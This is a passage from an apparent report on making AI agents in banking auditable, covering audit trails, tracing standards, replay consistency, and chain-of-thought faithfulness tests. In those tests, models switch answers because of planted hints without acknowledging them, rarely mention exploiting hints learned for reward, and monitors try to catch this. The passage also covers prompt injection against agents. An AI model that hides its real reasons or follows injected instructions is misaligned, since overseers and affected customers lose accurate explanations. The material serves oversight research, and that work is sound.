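SAFR's log can show that an agent had permission to act, but not that it had a good reason. Suppose the importer had already paid the freight company's October bill a week earlier, and the company sent it again under a new reference number. The 09:12 payment would still go to an approved payee, for the usual amount and within both limits, and the log would contain a plausible reason for a payment the importer didn't owe.

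The bank could add a rule to catch duplicates, but it can write rules only for mistakes it has thought of. The AI-specific controls on the quality of evidence might catch some other mistakes, but if those controls use a language model, they may misread the invoice in the same way as the agent.

The problem is more serious in lending, where decisions depend more on judgement. If the nurse's bank used a checkpoint, the decision to refuse her a loan would pass because her score was below the threshold. The checkpoint would catch the missing payslip only if the bank had a control that compared the income figure with her documents.

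A checkpoint also assesses only the actions an agent proposes. If the treasury agent overlooks the rice mill's invoice and never proposes the deposit, the checkpoint has no envelope to assess and the log has no entry. The importer may not learn of the mistake until the rice fails to arrive. To find such omissions, the bank would have to compare the invoices received with the payments the agent proposed.

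## Compliance and production agents built to be audited

SAFR's log covers the actions an agent proposes, but an auditor may also need to trace the work that led to them. Two teams have described financial agents they designed to make that work traceable. A Danish prototype investigates suspicious crypto trades, and an American system checks the identities of credit applicants. Both accounts come from people who helped build the systems, and neither includes an outside evaluation.

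### A prototype for investigating suspicious trades

Crypto firms, like banks, must check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) describe a prototype in which agents do much of this work. The researchers developed it over eight weeks with a start-up seeking a licence under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation.

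The team derived requirements for auditability, human oversight and closer attention to riskier cases from that regulation, along with the EU's fifth and sixth anti-money-laundering directives and the AI Act. The prototype covers six of the eight compliance tasks the team identified, including customer checks, monitoring, investigation and reporting.

Ordinary software scores each transaction and raises alerts. A coordinating agent passes the alerts to specialised agents. One investigates the trading history and another prepares the report. The log records each agent's actions, its stated reasons and any handover to another agent or a person. The investigating agent uses a store of rules and algorithms that the system adjusts over time, so an auditor would need to know what the store contained on the day of the decision.

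In one case, a new customer repeatedly traded digital collectibles back and forth with the same seller for about $60 to $65, below the level that triggers identity checks. The system gave the case a risk score of 70 and produced a report "ready for submission". Compliance officers handle exceptions and escalated cases, but Axelsen and colleagues don't say that an officer must approve every report before it is filed.

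In testing, the prototype generated more than three million alerts from 816,227 trades on the marketplace OpenSea. Compliance staff reviewed sample scenarios and compared the prototype's reports with the Danish authorities' template for a good report. They found the reports meaningful and usable. However, the evaluation did not measure how accurately the prototype detected crime, and regulators had not yet accepted it.

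The estimated savings are also doubtful. Axelsen and colleagues suggest the system could cut the work by more than 98%, because it prepares a case in under a minute while an analyst needs about two hours per report. Their example firm has 450,000 alerts a year, and they apply the two-hour figure to every alert, although many alerts never lead to a report. They also suggest the firm might keep six to eight compliance staff. Under the paper's assumptions about working hours, those staff would have one and a half to two minutes per alert.

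### A production system for identity checks

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that verify applicants for an American consumer credit product. The paper doesn't name the institution, whose records are confidential. It begins by matching six known security threats with the legal duties that make each one more serious for a lender.

| Threat | Regulatory consequence | Main control |
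|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A refusal notice may give reasons that differ from the real ones | Strip free text and personal data before the model sees a file |
| Unclear identity or authority | Nobody can show who made a decision or why an account had its access | Give each agent only the tools its role requires |
| Missing records | The lender can't reconstruct why it refused someone | Attach one case number to every action |
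| Misuse of tools | The lender can't show that the agent was unable to exceed its mandate | Check permission before each tool call |
| Data leaving its permitted location | Sending personal data abroad may break data protection law | Redact data before sending it to the model |
| No control point inside the agent | People can't effectively oversee or stop its actions | Send every tool call through one gateway |

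The duties come mainly from Regulation B, the AI Act and the GDPR, along with the suggestions in FINRA's 2026 report.

A coordinating agent takes each application through a fixed sequence. Other agents verify identity documents, retrieve a credit report, check the policy on bank transfers and determine whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinator then recommends passing, referring or rejecting the application and gives reasons. The agents look up the lender's rules in a store of human-approved documents, and the log records which version they used.

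Separate software extracts the necessary fields from the original documents and removes personal data or replaces it with codes, so the model never receives the documents themselves. This makes it harder for hidden instructions to reach the model, but people must handle any case that depends on information outside those fields. If the software had missed the nurse's second payslip, the model could not have detected it.

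The previous process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finish the same day. Human reviewers finish the rest within a week, so some of those applicants may wait longer than before. Roughly one in nine applicants never enters the process because they lack the two working contact channels, such as a phone number and an email address, that the security checks require. Counting them, about 71% of all applicants get a same-day result. Guda and colleagues don't report how often the agents' decisions were correct.

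### Least privilege in practice

At first, the agents used service accounts (logins for software) that had far more access than an identity check requires. The institution's access system assigned permissions by employees' jobs and had no process for limiting an agent to one task. Internal reviews found permissions that nobody could justify. No agent had misused them, but the excess access was still an audit failure.

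The remedy is a list of permitted tools for each workflow and role, which the gateway checks before every call. Guda and colleagues argue that such a list can also help the system handle more cases. If an outside service accepts R requests an hour and each case needs d of them, the system can process at most R/d cases an hour. When cases depend on several services, the lowest R/d is the limit. For example, if a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the limit is 300 cases an hour. If an agent makes six requests per case instead, the limit falls to 100.

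The argument is only partly right, because a list of permitted tools doesn't limit how often an agent uses them. The lender would also need a cap on calls per case.

### Why records caused more trouble than new attacks

In the deployment's most consequential failure, which involved no attacker, the agents kept applying an outdated verification policy until internal auditors noticed. The compliance team had dropped extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still awaiting human sign-off. Guda and colleagues describe the sign-off step as both the cause of this failure and part of the repair, so it is unclear when the institution introduced it.

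Nobody could reliably match the tool logs to individual applicants. Adding a case number meant changing and retesting every tool.

Guda and colleagues conclude that securing such agents depends more on auditability, least privilege and enforcement at system boundaries than on finding new kinds of attack. Researchers had already described the relevant attacks, but common agent software didn't provide the evidence a lender needs to give accurate reasons for a refusal, which it must do even when there has been no attack. Banks are used to checking requests as they cross a network boundary, but an agent can call a tool in the middle of its work, so the bank has to build a checkpoint at the tool call.

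This is persuasive for document checks, but it is based on one deployment. Guda and colleagues report no adversarial testing of the live system, and internal auditors are more likely to find missing records than to detect skilled attackers. An agent that reads unrestricted text or moves money might be more vulnerable to attacks.

The paper also includes a proof that a case passes a final check exactly when its records satisfy five control rules. The proof assumes that every tool call and model request passes through the controls, that the log includes every necessary field, that the permissions and policy labels are correct, and that nobody has altered the log. Given those assumptions, the result is close to a restatement of the design. Like SAFR's log, the check can't show that a decision was right, because a false value in an application could still lead to an outcome the policy allows.

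### What an audit trail should contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The fields below draw on this paper and the others in this section, with the nurse's loan as an example.

| Field | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
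| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom? | The loan agent, for the lending team |
| Mandate | What was it allowed to do? | Read applications and run the scoring model |
| Input | What information did it have, and when? | Two payslips and a credit report, with arrival times |
| Model version | Which system made the choice? | The model, instructions and settings in use |
| Tool call | What did it ask other software to do? | Score an applicant with income of $3,100 a month |
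| Result | What came back, and what followed? | A score of 641, then a refusal |
| Approval | Who reviewed it, and what did they see? | A loan officer, who saw only the agent's summary |

A shared case number must link these entries. For agents that follow written policies, the trail must also record the policy version, as the outdated verification rule showed.

One missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, a bank might require a loan officer to approve every refusal but have no field for approvals in its log. Nian and colleagues would call compliance "undecidable" in this case, because nobody can tell from the log whether the bank followed its rule, however many other events are recorded.

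*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on trading agents and finds no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision. Its list of useful evidence includes the agent's memory, messages between agents and records from outside the firm. The paper ranks the outside records above the agent's own account. In its fictional example, the agent's records show that it bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

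### Tracing standards

Engineers already use tracing to follow a request through several programs. Each operation produces a span, which records when the operation started and ended, along with other details. A trace links the spans that belong to the same request. Without common names for the details in a span, a bank would have to translate between its suppliers' formats.

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for data recorded about AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the model the software requested and the model that responded. The last two could help a bank notice that a supplier had replaced its model, provided the supplier reports the exact version.

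The conventions are still in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A bank that adopts them now should expect some names to change.

A trace that follows the conventions can still omit much of what an auditor needs. Recording the model's input and output text is optional because that text is likely to contain personal data. As *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out, a span for a tool call doesn't necessarily identify the person's objective or the authority behind the call. Ren and colleagues add that the conventions lack financial details, such as the intent behind an order.

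What software reports can also differ from what happened. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that a span may contain only a program's declaration that it did something, and that tools without tracing leave no span. This is another reason to keep the kind of independent record that Boksic recommends.

Even a good trace can be hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed multi-agent runs where the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

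### Making changes to a log visible

An audit trail is weak evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. Hash chaining makes edits easier to detect by including in each log entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code.

The nurse's application might produce these three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

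| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, agent reads first payslip: $3,100 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, agent reads second payslip: $1,600 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 14:03, agent sends scoring model an income of $3,100 | b94a | 20fd |

Suppose an employee later deletes the $1,600 from entry 2 to hide the mistake. The hash of entry 2 changes from b94a to, say, e358, but entry 3 still contains b94a. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

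An employee who controls the whole log could avoid this by also recalculating every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a gateway with a hash-chained log, acknowledges that such a rewrite is detectable only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere. For example, the bank could send 20fd to its outside auditor that evening. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly warns that if the operator alone keeps the log, people still have to trust the operator.

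Nian and colleagues rank logs from least to most protected: unprotected logs, logs that only accept new entries, hash-chained logs, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. None of these methods checks whether an entry is accurate, so if the agent misread the payslip at 14:02, a hash-chained log would preserve the error.

### The cost of keeping full records

Speed is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Storage also looks affordable. The payables agent in the staffing example took 200,000 steps a day, so at 50 kilobytes per step its log would grow by 10 gigabytes a day, or less than four terabytes a year. Scanned documents would add to this.

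Privacy is a harder problem because a full log duplicates payslips, account numbers and messages, which gives attackers another place to find them and more employees a reason to have access. The GDPR also requires firms to limit personal data to what they need. Guda and colleagues' design reduces the duplication by logging hashes of what each tool received and returned. The bank can use a hash to check that a payslip is the same one the agent used, but can't use it to recover a payslip it has deleted.

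Kodathala's system encrypts sensitive contents and can erase them while leaving the log entry in place, which keeps the chain intact. After erasure, an auditor could no longer read what the agent had read, so a lender would have to wait to erase the contents until its legal duty to keep the application had ended.

### A common description of what an agent may do

Besides an audit trail of what an agent did, a bank needs a clear statement of what it was supposed to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft from September, proposes a standard format for that statement. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

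A profile describes one agent as a particular institution has set it up, because the same product may have harmless access at one bank and dangerous access at another. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the profile's four main parts with an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts.

| Part of the profile | Range of options | Alert-review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Five tiers, from T0 (only reads or suggests) to T4 (acts without approval at the time) | T2: works through the alert, but an analyst approves the outcome |
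| Setting | An open list, starting with 52 financial uses | Retail alerts about certain suspicious payment patterns |
| Actions | Twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents | May read, analyse, draft and recommend; may not close cases or file reports |
| Containment | 55 possible controls in six layers | Read-only customer data, analyst approval and preserved records |

Each part is a claim that a test could disprove. If the approval log shows analysts accepting every recommendation without thinking, the agent counts as T3 rather than T2, regardless of its settings. Axelsen and colleagues' example firm, which has less than two minutes of staff time per alert, might struggle to support a T2 claim.

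The profile also states how strong the evidence is. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings. Level 2 adds tests by the institution, and Level 3 requires an independent assessor to run them. The overall level is the lowest among the four parts, so an agent with independently tested permissions but only a written claim about its autonomy would be at Level 1. A material change to the model, tools or permissions can invalidate the profile. Han similarly wants firms to renew an agent's authority after such changes.

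A runtime checkpoint would enforce the limits set out in a profile. But a profile doesn't assess fairness, explainability or the adequacy of cybersecurity. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can change between tests and that institutions have an incentive to describe them favourably.

They report no completed profiles for real deployments. They plan to test first whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. A failure like the outdated verification policy would be a harder test. The lender's rules changed while the agent, its tools and its permissions stayed the same, so the usual triggers for a new profile would probably have missed the change.

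## Experiments on replaying an agent's work and trusting its stated reasons

A complete audit trail for the nurse's application would show that the agent read both payslips but sent only one income figure to the scoring model. An auditor might ask whether the agent would do the same again, whether its stated reasons were the real ones, and whether anyone could find the cause inside the model. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly with exam questions and invented cases rather than real bank work.

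### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

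Replaying an agent's work often doesn't reproduce the same text, because computers round numbers and so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps four significant figures. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 0.8 to 1,000, it gets 1,001. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference like this can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

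The order of the sums can change because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A bank could therefore get a different answer depending on how many other customers were using the server. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause of these differences in 2025. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports that the company sent one large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

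Many systems let users set a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed makes random choices repeatable but doesn't prevent the arithmetic from varying between runs. Storing each number with more digits reduces this variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a small model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which the SGLang team later cut to about 34%. A bank that runs its own model can decide whether to accept that overhead, but a bank that rents one depends on its supplier to offer the option.

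### Repeating three financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, tested five models on three tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, wrote client summaries in a fixed format, and turned plain-English questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched.

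| Model, at temperature zero | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Raising the temperature slightly, to 0.2, cut Qwen's consistency on the annual reports to 56% and Granite's to 88%. Their queries and summaries stayed identical, probably because those tasks leave less room for rewording.

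Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, and that inconsistency is built into the architecture of very large ones. The second claim is poorly supported. They tested only one model of that size, and its database queries were more consistent (31%) at the higher temperature than at zero, which suggests 16 runs are too few for a precise rate. Thinking Machines Lab's repair also shows that consistency depends heavily on the software that runs a model. IBM makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores, so an independent test would be useful.

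The experiment measured repeatability rather than accuracy. A small model could misstate JPMorgan's revenue in the same words 16 times and score 100%.

### Repeating an agent's steps

When an agent repeats a task, its tool calls can vary as well as its wording. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of two invented tasks, sorting compliance alerts and handling errors in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each data case three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

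In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference, which could matter a great deal to the bank. The matching decisions are also less reliable than they seem, because the test software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a decision in the model's output, and the records don't show when this happened.

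The number of repeats affects the result too. Suppose an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the remaining 10%. The chance that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, but for eight runs it is 43%. A bank comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested two newer models on 100 cases of the same kinds and recorded what each tool received and returned. Each model ran each case three times, and 570 of the 600 runs were usable. The scores below are the average share of runs that matched the most common version for their case.

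| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95% | 94% |
| Tools used, in order | 69% | 67% |
| Tools, inputs and results, in order | 52% | 45% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. But in one run it worded its search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases. The three runs would have looked identical in an audit trail that recorded only the tools' names.

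Some of this variation is harmless. Khatchadourian counted any change in wording as a difference, including in the note an agent writes when it escalates a case. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which agents used tools and 0.69 for the inputs they gave those tools. Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where the tool order was most stable, compared with 61% where it was less stable. Variation in the inputs had no clear effect on success. It makes no difference whether an agent searches a contact list for "Alice" or "alice", but changing one digit of the account number given to a payment tool does matter.

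### When agreement is misleading

Repeated runs can agree perfectly when their records are all missing the same evidence. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs, and agreement remained perfect because each repeat had lost the same calls. A check for required tools found the deletions in only half of the runs, but comparing each record with a separate one, made as each tool finished, revealed them all. This further supports Boksic's advice to keep an independent record of an agent's traffic.

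Agents can also be consistently wrong. In the same test, a small model recommended "investigate" all three times when the rule required it to escalate.

The problem extends to AI that checks other agents' actions. Khatchadourian gave two AI checkers 108 constructed banking situations in which an action was permitted, was forbidden or lacked evidence. The first checker's repeated verdicts on the same situation agreed 98.7% of the time on average, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the rules. The second checker was less consistent (93.1%) but matched the rules more often (82.6%), so a bank that chose its runtime checkpoint for consistency alone would pick the less accurate checker.

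Firms can make an agent more repeatable by giving it less freedom. Two small models that had to use the same four tools to reconcile records repeated their work exactly in every usable set of eight runs. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's plan before the agent can call any tool, and rejects the plan if it does not follow a set format. The software raised measured reproducibility to 100% and improved task success. But a bank that fixes every step loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

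If the bank reruns the nurse's case against live systems months later, her credit report may have changed. Saving the tools' original responses, as Han suggests, solves this only if the agent sends the same queries, because a new query has no saved response.

### Planting a hint to test the stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent research papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

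Researchers test whether the reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the reasoning mentions it:

Faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

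If a hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged using six kinds of hints in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises these results and adds that the unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so a detailed account is not necessarily an honest one. When models learned in training to exploit hints for higher scores, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

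Young then ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were most likely to mention a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%) and least likely to mention one presented as their own earlier answer (35.5%). The second kind is more relevant to a bank because an agent with memory regularly sees its own earlier conclusions.

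These higher rates don't show that models have become more honest. Young's version of the test gave DeepSeek-R1 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the grading was looser. Within Young's study, switching to a second grading method raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. A bank could use such tests to compare models under the same method, but shouldn't treat any single rate as a property of the model.

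Young also searched for keywords associated with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A bank that saves only an agent's answers would therefore lose most of these mentions of the hints. It should also check whether its supplier provides the full reasoning or just a summary.

Models' stated reasons can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of this, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

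### Hints that reach the model through a tool

The payables agent gets most of its information from tools that open invoices and look up suppliers, whereas most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics or level of expertise, and asked for advice. The same information came either in the user's message or from a tool that returned, for example, emails or browsing history.

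When the information came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring their advice. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails than when they received a summary.

Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model follows a preference without saying so as:

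U = F × (1 − D)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and D is the share of those answers whose reasoning discloses it. U, which equals F × (1 − D), is the share of all answers that follow the preference without disclosing it in the reasoning. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In every model, U was higher for information from tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

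Asking the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases the gap narrowed only because the models became less open about information in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

The experiment concerned opinions rather than invoices, and the researchers wrote the tool calls, so the gap may differ for a working agent. But a bank that tests an agent's reasoning only with hints typed into a chat window would probably get too favourable a result.

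### Whether unfaithful reasoning can still reveal a problem

METR, which evaluates AI models, argues that the hint tests set an unnecessarily high standard. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), its researchers gave models mathematics problems too hard for them to solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complex that the models could use them only by working through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three where a model might have hidden both the clue and the steps it took to use it.

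METR also built a detector, a second language model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It usually worked even when the model never acknowledged using a clue in its reasoning, because a sudden correct answer to an otherwise impossible problem is a sign that the model used one.

Those error rates would still create a lot of work at a bank. In the earlier staffing example, 20 of 50,000 daily payments were going to the wrong account. A detector that performed as well on payments would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 1,900 legitimate ones.

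The detector would probably do worse on many financial decisions. Gema and colleagues asked a monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify answers that followed a person's preferences. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02 when the preference came from the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

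The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. METR's models couldn't have solved the problems without the clues, whereas a model might give the same political advice with or without knowing the user's views. A loan refusal is more like the political advice. An applicant's postcode could tip a borderline decision without any written steps, and the agent could cite a real weakness in the application instead. So reading the reasoning is more promising for catching an agent that plans a complicated deception than for proving why it refused the nurse.

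OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* adds that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide things there. But Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the benefit may not last if training changes or models get larger.

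Showing a checker the agent's reasons can also make the checker's decisions worse. In one of the *DFAH-Bench* tests, an AI checker had to decide whether to allow an expired referral offer. It approved 18 of 20 requests with the agent's written rationale and 1 of 20 without it. This was a single scenario, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so the result doesn't prove that the agent's argument persuaded the checker. Still, a bank could easily run the same comparison on its own checker.

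### Dividing a score among its inputs

For conventional models, analysts can calculate reasons instead of asking for them. One of the best-known methods comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a credit score, his method divides the score among the facts about the applicant.

Suppose a scoring model gives an applicant 10 points with neither a high income nor a long credit history, 14 with only a high income, 12 with only a long credit history and 20 with both. The two factors together add 10 points, but how much each contributes depends on which is added first. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders.

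| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

For n factors, the value of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in the group, and v(S) is the score with only those factors present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i, and the second is what i adds to the group's score.

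The values always add up to the whole difference, here 6 + 4 = 10. But the lender has to decide what "without" a factor means. It could replace the applicant's income with zero, the average or the minimum for approval, and each choice can give different values. The number of combinations also grows quickly, to more than a million for 20 factors, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

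For the nurse, the method might correctly show that her income of $3,100 a month lowered her score more than anything else. That explains the score of 641, but not why the agent left out the other $1,600 or asked for a score before resolving the difference between her payslips. The agent made those choices before the scoring model received anything.

In principle, the bank could treat the documents as the factors and measure how often the agent refuses the loan with each combination. Ten documents would give 1,024 combinations. If the bank ran each one 20 times to allow for the agent's randomness, it would need more than 20,000 runs to explain a single refusal. Removing one document at a time would take fewer runs but could miss cases where two documents matter only together.

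*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Gao that used Shapley values to estimate how much each token in a model's written reasoning mattered. It also cites experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which models sometimes reached the right answer even after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In those cases, the written steps can't have been essential.

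### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads an invoice, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that tries to predict a particular fact from them. To build one for the payables agent, researchers could record the activations for thousands of invoices, label each invoice according to whether its account number had changed, and train the probe on half of them. A simple probe calculates:

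p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the probe correctly classifies the other half, the model's activations contain information about the changed account number. The agent might still have proposed the payment without using that information. Young cites research that used probes to look for signs that an answer was correct or incorrect when the written reasoning contained none.

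Probes detect only what researchers choose to look for. Feature-level analysis breaks the activations into many recurring patterns, called features, without researchers choosing a fact in advance. Only a few features are active at once. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and name it accordingly, for example "changed payment details". To test whether a feature affects the agent's decision, they can suppress it and see whether the agent still proposes the payment. This test provides stronger evidence than a probe, but the name is still a human interpretation and the features may not capture everything in the activations.

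In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry* (2024), Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan asked GPT-2 Small to identify possible violations of fair-lending law. They swapped activations between original and altered prompts to see which parts of the model affected its answer, and found that a few components played a large role. But GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the models that run agents, and the task was a single judgement about a short text rather than a series of tool calls.

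A bank that rents a closed model usually can't try any of this, because it only exchanges text with the supplier and the activations stay on the supplier's servers. It can still vary the inputs and compare the results, as with Shapley values, but it would need the supplier's help to build a probe or suppress a feature. Khatchadourian and Franco favoured open models for a similar reason. They wanted to examine how the software handled seeds and random choices.

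### Whether inspectable systems have to be less accurate

The FSB advises firms to consider a more explainable system even if it performs worse. The performance loss depends on what the firm wants to inspect, and several of these experiments found no loss.

In Young's results, the more accurate models generally acknowledged the hints more often. The six with the best scores on the original questions had an average faithfulness rate of about 78%, compared with about 60% for the other six. Yagubyan's agents were more often correct when they used tools in a consistent order. The agents in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* completed more tasks after the software began checking their plans.

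Adding an AI checker can reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Khatchadourian had agents attempt 90 simulated banking tasks three times each. With basic software checks, they completed 121 of the 270 attempts. When an AI checker also had to approve changes to the bank's records, they completed 81 with one checker and 70 with another. The few unknown outcomes could not change this order. Some of the drop may have come from actions the checkers correctly stopped, but much of it occurred because the software blocked many requests that were too long to send to a checker.

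A bank may give up the most by choosing a model whose internals it can examine, since that rules out closed models, however capable. This may not matter much for credit scoring. If Asaad is right that decision trees can beat language models at that task, a lender can have a system that is both more accurate and more transparent. But a decision tree is harder to use for tasks such as reading a nurse's payslips from two hospitals.

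## Tests of prompt injection against agents with banking tools

An agent that reads invoices and payslips also reads any instructions their senders have put in them for the agent. Researchers have measured how often such prompt injections succeed, beginning in 2024 with a simulated bank account. Success rates appear much lower for newer models, but they can still matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day.

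### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

Websites have long had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models.

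A language model reads instructions and documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. A developer can label an invoice as data, but the label is part of the same text. Training can make the model more likely to treat the invoice as data, but can't guarantee that it will.

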